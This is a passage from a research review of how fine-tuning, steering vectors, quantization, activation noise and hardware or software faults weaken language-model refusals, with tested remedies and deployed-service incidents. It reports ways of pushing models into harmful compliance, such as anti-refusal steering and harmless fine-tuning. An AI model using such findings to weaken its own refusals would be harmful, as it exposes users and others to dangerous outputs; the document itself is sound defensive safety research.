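Results have changed over time for models that customers can only fine-tune through a company's service. In 2023, fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less safe. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, on the same kinds of data, its harmfulness score fell below the original model's. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation, and they infer that OpenAI had added protections during or after training. Their result therefore applies to the service as a whole and is little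 evidence of how fragile the model itself is. Guo and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and leave the question open for the largest models.

### Scores that shift between runs

Fine-tuning also makes safety harder to measure. Fraser and colleagues made 150 fine-tuned versions of two small open models, repeating each recipe with five random seeds, and tested them on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A researcher who trained one model with a proposed safeguard and one without could mistake a difference that large for a benefit of the safeguard.

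Results from repeated tests of the same model varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to insult foreign students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user on one try and wrote the insults on another. A likely reason is that fine-tuning had moved more requests close to the boundary between refusing and complying. If so, harmless fine-tuning would also make a model more sensitive to sampling, rounding and other small disturbances.

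In another test, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers. The unfamiliar content or format of the original answers therefore seems to cause most of the harm, although a model's own answers probably also change its weights less.

A later study from the same institute found little lasting harm to safety in its larger models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers, and picked the version that did best at each task, as a developer would. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time before training and between 3.6% and 7.8% of the time afterwards, depending on the task. Safety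 generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered.

Some apparent safety failures came from the judge model. Qwen3-4B's measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. It had learned to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of those letters unsafe. Results could also reverse depending on the test requests. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of requests.

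Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results differ most from Guo and colleagues' on Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the difference probably comes from LoRA, which also did little damage with 100 examples in Guo and colleagues' tests. LoRA can't be the only reason, because 5,000 Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance to 44.8% even with LoRA. The two groups also used different data, training settings, requests and judges.

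### Steering vectors for harmless traits

Steering does not change a model's weights, so a developer can switch it off, but while it is on it can affect the model as much as some fine-tuning does. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested two vectors built from harmless data, using plainly worded versions of the 400 text requests in HarmBench. The first vector made models produce JSON, a structured data format, more reliably. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74% and the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

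The second vector was meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 2% of these before steering and none after it, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. This is less surprising than the JSON result, since the vector was designed to reduce refusals and nothing confines it to harmless requests.

The researchers also mapped the activations for harmful requests at one late layer in two dimensions. Both steering vectors moved a similar share of them to the side where harmless requests lay (60.8% and 58.2%), although the JSON vector generally did less harm. Moving to that side is therefore a poor guide to whether a refusal will fail.

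Li and colleagues found a larger effect from a vector for "self-awareness", which they built by comparing activations for multiple-choice answers that showed the trait with activations for answers that didn't. It raised Qwen2.5 14B's harmful compliance on plain requests from 4% to 42%. This is an extreme case, as vectors changed that model's rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points, up or down, across all the traits and strengths they tried.

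A trait's meaning poorly predicted its effect. Vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing gay and transgender rights both made models refuse more often. Both vectors pointed along the refusal direction, while the self-awareness vector pointed against it.

Overlap with the refusal direction mattered more in larger models. Under one jailbreak, a steering vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction would raise harmful compliance by about 4 points per unit of steering strength in Llama 2 7B, and by about 19 in Qwen2.5 32B. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, overlap barely predicted harmful compliance.

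### Directed changes and random noise of similar size

Published figures allow a rough comparison between fine-tuning and random noise for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench requests with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.003 added to its weights.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of the same model on 100 examples, using 25 updates. If they used Adam, the usual training algorithm, each update would have moved a weight by at most roughly 0.00005, and the whole run by at most about 0.00125. That is less than half the standard deviation of the noise, yet the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose to 63.6%.

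The two tests used different requests and scoring, and many AdvBench requests are blatant, which makes them easier to refuse. Those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap. Peng and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging a model out of its safety basin, which suggests that the model has to move far. Here a short move in a particular direction seems to have been enough. Similarly, real rounding errors shifted compliance in Kaya's tests, while random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average.

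The contrast is weaker for steering. Li and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5 7B on JailbreakBench. Trait vectors changed its harmful compliance by 2.9 points on average, in either direction, while random vectors half as long as the activations raised it by 3.8 points. The strengths weren't matched, so these figures don't show which kind of vector is more dangerous at equal length. They suggest that steering with a typical harmless trait is no worse than adding a large random vector, and that the main danger comes from the few vectors that happen to reduce refusals.

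## Remedies that have been tested

Researchers have tried to make refusals more robust with extra training and with less damaging ways of rounding a model's numbers. Engineers have also developed ways to detect hardware faults or limit the damage they do. Few tests of these remedies count harmful answers to plain requests under the relevant disturbance, so most of the evidence on refusals is indirect.

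### Training on disturbed weights

Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples. They then added ten steps of zeroth-order refinement, a kind of training that uses only the value of the loss and never computes its slope directly. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a list v of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight.
2. Move the weights a small distance β along v and measure the safety loss f, then do the same in the opposite direction.
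3. Estimate the slope as g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β.
4. Move the weights a small step against g.

A single estimate is very noisy because it uses only one random direction among billions. But its average over all possible v equals the slope of E[f(θ + βv)], the average loss near the current weights. Unlike ordinary training, which lowers the loss at one point, refinement lowers this average.

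For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its loss is 10θ when θ is positive and −θ when θ is negative. Ordinary training stops at θ = 0, where the loss is lowest. With β = 0.1 and v = 1, refinement measures a loss of 1 at θ = 0.1 and 0.1 at θ = −0.1. The estimated slope is 4.5, so refinement moves the weight in the negative direction. At θ = −0.1, the undisturbed loss has risen from 0 to 0.1, but the average loss after a push of 0.1 in either direction has fallen from 0.55 to 0.1.

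Refinement would be too slow to replace ordinary safety training, because its noisy estimates require very small steps. To get the most from a small number of steps, Liu and colleagues refined only the four layers where disturbances did the most harm. To find them, they disturbed one layer at a time, first with random noise and then with rounding, and ranked the layers by a score that combined the two increases in safety loss.

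The table shows harmful compliance at each stage, as measured by the HarmBench classifier.

| Disturbance | Original model | After extra safety training | After refinement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| W4A16 | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| W4A4 | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

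Ordinary training accounted for 11 points of the 13-point fall under W4A4. Refinement added 2.3 points, or about seven answers if the test had 300 requests. With Llama Guard 3, the reduction from refinement under W4A4 was larger, from 25.0% to 17.7%. Under weight noise the HarmBench rate fell by only 1.3 points, and the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 14.7% to 15.6%.

The small gain under weight noise may not come from refinement. Liu and colleagues also chose layers by two pruning scores, which estimate how much a model depends on particular weights. Those versions had the same HarmBench rate of 10.7% and almost the same perplexity, even though different layers were refined. When the researchers refined every layer, none of the three rates changed under this noise. Something else that the three layer-selected versions share, such as the bfloat16 format listed in their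 settings, could explain the gain.

Under W4A4, the choice of layers seemed to matter much more. Refining the layers with the highest pruning scores gave rates of 16.7% and 19.3%, both worse than no refinement. Either refining the wrong layers does harm, or the results vary by several points by chance. The second explanation is plausible because a tiny change in the weights can make some of them round to a different level. In Kaya's tests, a single random error of the size that rounding produces moved one model's compliance by 6.5 points. Refining only the sensitive layers wasn't always best either. Under W4A16, refining all layers gave a lower rate (6.7%) than refining the selected four (9.0%).

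The most useful control compared a model given 110 steps of ordinary training with one given 100 ordinary steps and ten of refinement. The refined model had a lower average rate across the three measures under every disturbance. Both models had the same number of training steps, so extra steps can't explain the benefit. Repeating both procedures with several random seeds would show how reliable the benefit is.

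Refinement took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary training, and needed about a third of the peak memory. It left perplexity almost unchanged at 9.4, whereas the ordinary training had raised it from 8.3 to 9.4 and lowered average accuracy from 67.8% to 66.5%. Liu and colleagues didn't count refusals of harmless requests, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

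### Whether more safety tuning helps

These results seem to contradict Shahani and colleagues, who found that deeper safety tuning gave no extra protection against activation noise. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 extra steps lowered harmful compliance under every disturbance. But the extra steps also lowered it without any disturbance, so the rates under disturbance could have fallen even if the model was no more resistant to noise. A better test of resistance is how much each disturbance raises harmful compliance above the undisturbed rate.

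| Disturbance | Rise before extra training (points) | Rise after extra training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| W4A16 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| W4A4 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 12.7 | 14.1 |

Extra training made the model much more resistant to rounding, but random noise still raised harmful compliance by about as much as before. Shahani and colleagues used activation noise, so the two studies agree more than they first appear to. How well they agree depends partly on how compliance is judged. At α = 0.10, the extra training reduced the rise measured by Llama Guard 3 from 29 points to 20, but the rise measured by refusal phrases stayed at about 18 or 19.

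The studies may also have tested different remedies. Liu and colleagues gave the model more ordinary training, while the "deeper" tuning that Shahani and colleagues tested may mean training that reaches later tokens. Without Shahani and colleagues' starting rates, readers cannot check whether deeper tuning lowered the final rate, as extra training did in Liu and colleagues' study.

Extra safety training improved the final rate, which matters more to a company running a model than the size of the rise. This benefit may not last if somebody later fine-tunes the model. In one test by Guo and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning removed nearly all the effect of 10,000 extra safety examples.

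### Training against the worst small change

Refinement averages over random changes to the weights. Yang and colleagues instead train against the most damaging small change they can find, a method they call selective geometry control. They first select the 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety. They then compute the slope g of the loss for those neurons' weights and take a step of length ρ uphill:

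ε = ρg / ‖g‖.

Next they compute the slope of the loss at θ + ε and use it to update the original weights θ. This favours solutions where even an uphill step raises the loss only a little. To save time, they do this only on every fifth training step and train normally on the others.

The fairest comparison used Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimization (DPO), and varied only which weights received this protection. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on four sets of requests outside the training data.

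| Weights protected | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 28.6% |
| All weights | 26.8% |
| Selected neurons | 26.3% |

The method removed about one harmful answer in 11. Choosing which neurons to protect added only half a point to the benefit of protecting everything. On requests from the training collection, selective protection did slightly worse than no protection (27.3% compared with 26.6%).

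Yang and colleagues also report much lower rates, but better training data and objectives account for most of the difference. A version of DPO that allows for unreliable preference labels cut the rate to 3.7% on its own. Adding scores from a separate reward model lowered it to 2.3%, and then adding geometry control lowered it to 1.3%.

The method made the model flatter. The largest curvature of the loss was 25.2 in the untuned model, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after the improved DPO and 6.2 with geometry control. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that safety tuning flattens a model.

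In the simplified theory, the largest change that is certain to be safe is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the largest curvature. Lowering λ from 9.5 to 6.2 would therefore allow a change about 23% larger, if nothing else differed. It is still unclear whether this protects a running model, because the main experiments tested unfamiliar requests and wrong labels in the training data, not noise added to the finished model or rounding of its weights. Training Llama-3-8B took 89 minutes with the simpler form of the method, compared with 46 for DPO.

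### Quantization that tries to keep refusals

To make quantization protect refusals, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add the untuned model as an example of what to avoid. Before rounding, their method rescales and rotates the model's numbers so as to minimise

D(tuned, quantized) − αD(untuned, quantized),

where D measures how much two models' token probabilities differ. The first term keeps the quantized model close to the safety-tuned one on the 500 tokens that the tuned model finds most likely. The second pushes it away from the untuned model on the 500 tokens where safety tuning and other fine-tuning had changed the probabilities most. The method needs only 128 samples of ordinary text and no harmful requests.

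With the new objective, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench after W4A4 rounding, compared with 62.6 before rounding and 57.5 with the best rival method. The objective therefore avoided about half of the loss seen with that rival. Wee and colleagues also tested three standard objectives in the same procedure. With these, the model scored between 57.2 and 58.0 on SafetyBench, but its MMLU scores were almost the same with all four objectives, so the gain seems to be specific to safety, at least in this model. In Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best rival was only 0.3 points.

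SafetyBench measures whether a model picks the right answers to questions about safety, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model could know that an act is dangerous and still explain how to do it. Wee and colleagues also sent harmful AdvBench requests to Qwen2-7B, and their method again did best, but they report this test for only that model. Part of the method's advantage may also come from picking the best of several values of α, since Llama's SafetyBench score was 58.1 at α = 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1.

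Tan and colleagues use quantization to repair refusals that fine-tuning has damaged. Their method, Q-realign, first trains a simple classifier for each layer of the original safety-tuned model to separate activations for harmful and harmless requests. It then adjusts the rounding of the fine-tuned model to keep activations for harmless requests the same and move those for harmful requests back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. The method uses 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones.

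Q-realign was tested mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. With 8-bit weights and activations, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 44.2% to 8.7%, while the best rival method reduced it to 15.0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.8% with Q-realign. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, which is closer to an innocent mistake, the share of harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 0.8%, a similar proportional reduction but a much smaller absolute one.

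With W4A4 rounding, the Q-realign model gave harmful answers only 2.9% of the time, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to chance. Tan and colleagues call the low harmful rate meaningless for that reason. MMLU can reveal such a collapse, but it wouldn't show whether a working model had started to refuse harmless requests.

### Catching faults before they reach an answer

Training and careful rounding can't restore a weight after a hardware fault has changed it, but error-correcting memory sometimes can. It stores extra check bits with each block of data. The common design corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three or more can go undetected or cause a wrong correction. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) cite field studies in which many memory faults were too large for this design, and recommend stronger codes that can survive the failure of a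 whole memory chip. These codes protect only stored data, so they can't detect when a processor multiplies two correct numbers and gets the wrong result.

LM-Fix checks for damage by running the model on a fixed piece of text. While the model is known to be sound, the software saves the numbers that the model's final layer produces for that text. Later it runs the text again, and any difference in those numbers means that something has changed. The check can run either at regular intervals or after every answer, before the user sees it.

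Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 single-bit flips into each of ten models. With a test text of 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. Longer texts increased both detection and running time. For Llama 3.1 8B in bfloat16, going from 200 to 1,000 tokens raised detection from 93.6% to 98.1% and the extra running time from 4% to 17%. Detection was close to 100% when several bits flipped at once.

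After detecting a fault, LM-Fix clears the processor's cache in case the error is there. If the fault remains, it compares each layer with a saved reference, finds the rows and columns that contain wrong weights, and solves linear equations to recover the original values. It can repair up to 50 weights in a layer. Repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model, but the saved data took up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model.

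The flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them safe for this reason, but didn't test refusals. Such small errors could still change whether a model refuses a request that is very close to its refusal boundary, much as a change in batching can.

A larger gap is that LM-Fix can miss a momentary error in one multiplication, which can change an answer and be gone before the check begins. A fault in a stored weight lasts until the check finds it, so LM-Fix should usually catch faults like the one that made Rubey and colleagues' agent obey more hostile instructions. The check also requires an exact match, so on a busy server it would need to run separately or use batch-invariant kernels to avoid false alarms from harmless rounding differences.

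### Spreading the damage

Another approach leaves the fault in place and limits its effect. Liu and Chen had traced some collapses to weights that multiply an unusually large activation. Their remedy, Rotated Robustness, rotates the activations X and the weights W in matching ways:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so multiplying by QQᵀ changes nothing and the two sides are equal apart from rounding. But the rotation spreads a large activation over many positions. An activation of 6 spread evenly over 4,096 positions contributes 6/√4,096, or about 0.09, to each. An error in any single weight then multiplies a much smaller value.

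When Liu and Chen repeated their random-flip trials with rotation on the four larger models, perplexity never passed 100 in 1,000 trials per model. This is a clear improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, which had collapsed in 3.4% of trials without rotation. The other three had collapsed in 0.2% of trials or less, so 1,000 trials are too few to show that rotation reduced their risk. A plain rotation designed by other researchers for quantization worked equally well against random flips, so the more elaborate version seems to matter mainly against deliberately chosen ones.

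Rotation added less than 0.6% to storage, slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14%, and slowed token generation by 0.5% to 10%. Rotation would offer little protection to weights in bfloat16, where one flipped exponent bit can produce a number so large that multiplying it by 0.09 makes no practical difference. Liu and Chen measured perplexity and performance on ordinary tasks but did not test the effect on refusals.

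### Reasoning before answering

Shahani and colleagues found that noise weakened refusals but left chain-of-thought reasoning largely intact. This suggests another remedy, training models to reason about whether a request is harmful before they answer. A refusal would then depend on a whole argument instead of a few opening words, and the model could notice and correct a mistake before answering.

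However, the finding concerns reasoning about ordinary problems and doesn't show that a refusal reached by reasoning would survive the same noise. A direct test would apply the same disturbance to one model with its reasoning on and off, and count harmful answers and mistaken refusals in each case. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a reasoning model's mathematics accuracy varied by 9 percentage points when only the hardware and batch size changed. Wen and colleagues found that bit flips can produce fluent text with faulty logic. Longer answers also give errors more chances to occur. If each token had a 0.01% chance of causing an error, the risk of at least one would be 0.2% over 20 tokens and 9.5% over 1,000. The reasoning model would have to recover from about 98% of its errors to match the shorter answer's risk. Reasoning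 could still reduce the overall risk if it widened the refusal margin enough to make such errors much rarer.

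## Disturbances observed in deployed systems

The laboratory results matter more if disturbances of a similar kind and size often occur in real systems. The best figures on how often they occur come from companies that train large models, because a single faulty processor can stop a job running on thousands of others. A few companies have also explained why their chatbots gave bad answers for days or weeks.

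### How often processors make silent errors

Google's engineers estimate that about 1,000 per million of the company's chips cause silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that no error check reports. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, found between 318 and 1,857 such chips per million on 11 computing platforms. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate, about one fault per thousand devices, and puts the historical rate of bit flips from soft errors at one per million devices. Defective chips are therefore now a much larger problem than soft errors from cosmic rays.

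Defective chips usually produce correct outputs. The median rate for Google's defective AI accelerators was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked operation, or about one every 45 days. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, the rate across the fleet is roughly 0.9 wrong outputs per million chip-hours.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, monitored 35 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time during training and found 18 incidents of silent corruption, caused by 13 faulty GPUs. Most of the incidents set off no alarm in the training software.

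Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 took 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Altenbernd and colleagues note that silent corruption caused six of them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven machines.

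| Fleet or job | Event counted | Events per million processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI accelerators | Wrong outputs | 0.9 |
| ByteDance training | Confirmed incidents | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 training | Interruptions | 0.3 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions | 0.7 |

These rates are calculated from the published counts, assuming eight GPUs per server for the last one. They are surprisingly close, given that they measure different things. The three training rates include only detected errors, so the true rates are probably higher.

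The rates also allow a rough estimate of how many requests to a chat service silent errors would affect. If each processor handles 1,000 requests an hour, the fleet makes one silent error per million processor-hours, and each error affects one request, then about one request in a billion would be affected. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B, running normally, answered 1.6% of plain harmful requests harmfully, and random faults would add almost nothing to that average.

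Machines vary widely around the average, though. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance by repeating the work that had exposed each fault. The worst GPUs went wrong on every repeat and the mildest on about one in 100 million. One of the worst GPUs could corrupt a large share of its answers until somebody removed it.

Memory errors are far more common, but error correction catches most of them. Huawei recorded an average of 35 errors per device per month in the memory of 15,000 accelerators, according to *RangeGuard* (2026). Newer memory corrects many errors internally. When the hardware detects an error it can't correct, the job usually stops. This happened 72 times during the Llama 3 run, or once every 18 hours.

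### What real faults look like

All the faults that Lei and colleagues found were permanent defects that recurred on the same GPU, but none caused an error every time. When the researchers trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, only one run differed from the others. Whether an error occurred also depended on the numbers being multiplied.

A real defect may corrupt the same operation repeatedly, but only for certain inputs. Neither of the usual laboratory designs reproduces this pattern. Noise that is resampled each time has no fixed location, and a fixed vector affects every token regardless of the text.

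Many fault-injection experiments flip bits in stored weights, but Zheng and colleagues report that the silent errors in ByteDance's machines arose during calculation, not in memory, which had error correction. Flips in stored weights may be a better model of phones and laptops, which often lack such protection. Flipping one bit at a time is also unrepresentative. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a large simulation of faults in a GPU's logic circuits, in which single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

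Errors from defective GPUs vary widely in size. When Zheng and colleagues multiplied matrices of 32-bit numbers on three defective GPUs, the average error stayed below 0.001 on one and reached roughly 10,000 on another. Four GPUs with faults in matrix multiplication still gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, the formats that many language models use. This is reassuring but covers few devices, and other GPUs in the study failed first in different operations, such as attention or the rescaling of activations.

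Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, ran a language model on GPUs with real faults. In one series, all 220 requests to Qwen3.5-4B produced not-a-number values, which the serving program detected, and the model completed no task. An earlier series of 240 requests, on GPUs with a different class of fault, had the same result. These GPUs were probably too badly damaged for the model to give a fluent harmful answer.

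In another experiment, Yi and colleagues tested subtler errors by giving document-search scores computed on faulty GPUs to agents running on healthy hardware. The agents used the scores to find papers and judge scientific claims. Their verdict changed in two of 382 comparisons, the same number as when the run was repeated with correct scores.

The researchers selected cases where the fault had altered the top search results and found seven in which the agents cited different evidence every time but reached the same verdict. The experiment didn't involve refusals, and the errors entered through a tool rather than the model's own activations. Still, it is one of the few tests to use errors from real defective hardware. The errors typically had no larger effect than the ordinary variation between runs.

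Companies often find defective chips late. ByteDance found only 25% of its cases before the GPUs entered service, and another 40% appeared about a year afterwards. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. New hardware can also bring new faults. Meta had to deal with silent corruption when it began training on AMD's MI350X processors, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

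Damage during training can corrupt the model's weights. In one case at Meta, the values of 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found this kind of corruption by testing the model, and some investigations took several days.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Software faults have affected far more answers than any publicly reported hardware fault. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why Claude models had been giving worse answers since early August.

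| Bug | Began | What users saw | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler fault in token selection | 25 August | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

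The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The compiler fault is the most relevant to refusals. Claude computed the probabilities of its next tokens in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for Google's TPU chips, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the selection.

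Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the selection code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second problem. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

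A fault that discards the most probable token can defeat a refusal however large its margin is, whereas rounding and noise mostly flip close decisions. Under such a fault, a refusal with a probability of 99.9% is no safer than one with 51%. The next most probable token might begin another refusal, but different refusals can share a first word. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, usually refused with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and losing "I" would rule out both. This consequence is hypothetical, and a model could also return to refusing a few words later.

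Anthropic does not report any harmful answers or failures to refuse from the three bugs, but it gives no refusal rates for the affected weeks. Its usual checks include safety evaluations as well as benchmarks. The evaluations it ran did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. The first bug ran for 30 days before the main fix. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. If a company takes weeks to confirm that answers have become worse in general, it could easily miss a small rise in harmful answers to rare requests.

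### Other incidents

In other published cases, the most visible symptom is nonsensical output. OpenAI (2024) traced a burst of meaningless ChatGPT answers in February 2024 to kernels that gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations. In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok sent users strings of unrelated words (The American Bazaar, *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot*, 2026). xAI called this a rare temporary glitch and gave no technical cause. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) lists the problem as resolved.

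Quality can also decline for reasons unrelated to noise or hardware faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints in spring 2026 to three changes to the company's products. The systems that run the models were working normally, but one change lowered the default amount of reasoning, another had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to write less.

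OpenAI has documented a hardware fault, though not in the processors that run its models. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in a service that ChatGPT uses to search for data, some of which came from a single machine whose processor did arithmetic incorrectly. Engineers found the machine only after analysing a year of crash records together, and several weeks of stress testing failed to reproduce the error. The crashes stopped when they took the machine out of service.

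No published account appears to trace a harmful answer from a real service to a random hardware fault or a rounding difference. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because people complain about gibberish, but someone who asks for a phishing email and gets one has no reason to report it. Even if a company found such an answer, it would have trouble identifying the cause, since ordinary sampling also produces harmful answers occasionally. Engineers would need to replay the request with the same seed and batch on the same hardware, then compare the result with one from a healthy machine.

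### How laboratory disturbances compare in size

Most laboratory disturbances are much larger than the rounding that happens in every answer.

| Disturbance | Size | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding a number to bfloat16 | At most about 0.4% of the number | Every answer from a model that uses bfloat16 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits, in Kaya's tests | About 9% of the weights' length | Every answer from a model rounded this way |
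| Activation noise, in Liu and colleagues' tests | 5% to 12% of the activations' standard deviation | Laboratory |
| Random vectors, in Korznikov and colleagues' later tests | 50% or 75% of the activations' average length | Laboratory |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. A 9% error in a layer's weights changes the layer's output by about 9% if the error is unrelated to the input. That output is then added to the residual stream, so the stream changes by a smaller percentage, but errors from many layers build up. Bfloat16 rounding errors also build up, but the milder of the two random vectors is about 125 times as large as the largest possible error from a single rounding.

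Comparing disturbances by their effect on the final scores avoids some of these problems. The standard deviations given earlier were about 0.08 for batching in bfloat16, 1.3 for rounding to four bits and 1.8 for sampling at temperature 1. Sampling, which chat services use to add randomness on purpose, therefore has the largest effect of the three.

The experiments on batching, sampling, typing errors, 4-bit rounding and harmless fine-tuning test conditions similar to those in ordinary operation. Liu and colleagues' mildest activation noise is similar in size to the error from 4-bit rounding, but their stronger noise and Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors are stress tests.

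Many fault-injection experiments are stress tests. Altenbernd and colleagues call their own experiments stress tests because they injected errors more often than large training systems report them. Liu and Chen flipped about 15.7 million bits at once in Qwen2.5-7B. At the memory error rate Huawei measured, one accelerator would take about 37,000 years to accumulate that many errors, if each flipped a single bit. Rubey and colleagues damaged only one weight per run, which is closer to a real accident.

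### Frontier models

The main studies of refusals under activation noise, weight rounding and bit flips tested open models, mostly with fewer than about 30 billion parameters. They did not include the most capable models available. These experiments require access to a model's weights or activations, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release for their leading models.

Outside researchers can still change whatever a service lets customers control. They have tested GPT-4o with random misspellings, Gemini 3 models with varied speech and GPT-4o-mini after harmless fine-tuning. None of these tests shows how a frontier model responds to a faulty processor or a busy server.

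Results from small models may not apply to larger ones, which might have wider refusal margins but also run across many chips, any of which could be defective. Developers can run the missing tests, since they control the weights and the hardware. Anthropic already requires Claude to behave equivalently on three kinds of processor, and after the 2025 bugs it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. Adding plain harmful requests to those evaluations would let the company measure refusals under real serving conditions.

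## Consequences for safety-critical use

Safety engineers usually want a limit on how often a system will fail in future use. A benchmark score alone doesn't provide one, even when a company measures refusals on its own servers. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim has to specify the users, the conditions of use, what counts as a failure and how uncertain the estimate is.

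### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the model passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, so a model that passes 1,000 tests could still fail three times in every 1,000. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a side effect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

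The bound assumes that the judge detects every harmful answer. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to six per 1,000.

The tests also have to be independent. A million answers without a failure from one healthy processor are no evidence about a defective one elsewhere. To put an upper bound on the share of processors with weakened refusals, a company has to count the processors it tested instead of the answers. If it tested 1,000 processors and found no problem, up to 0.3% of the fleet could still be affected, which is about three times the share of chips that Google's engineers estimate to be silently faulty.

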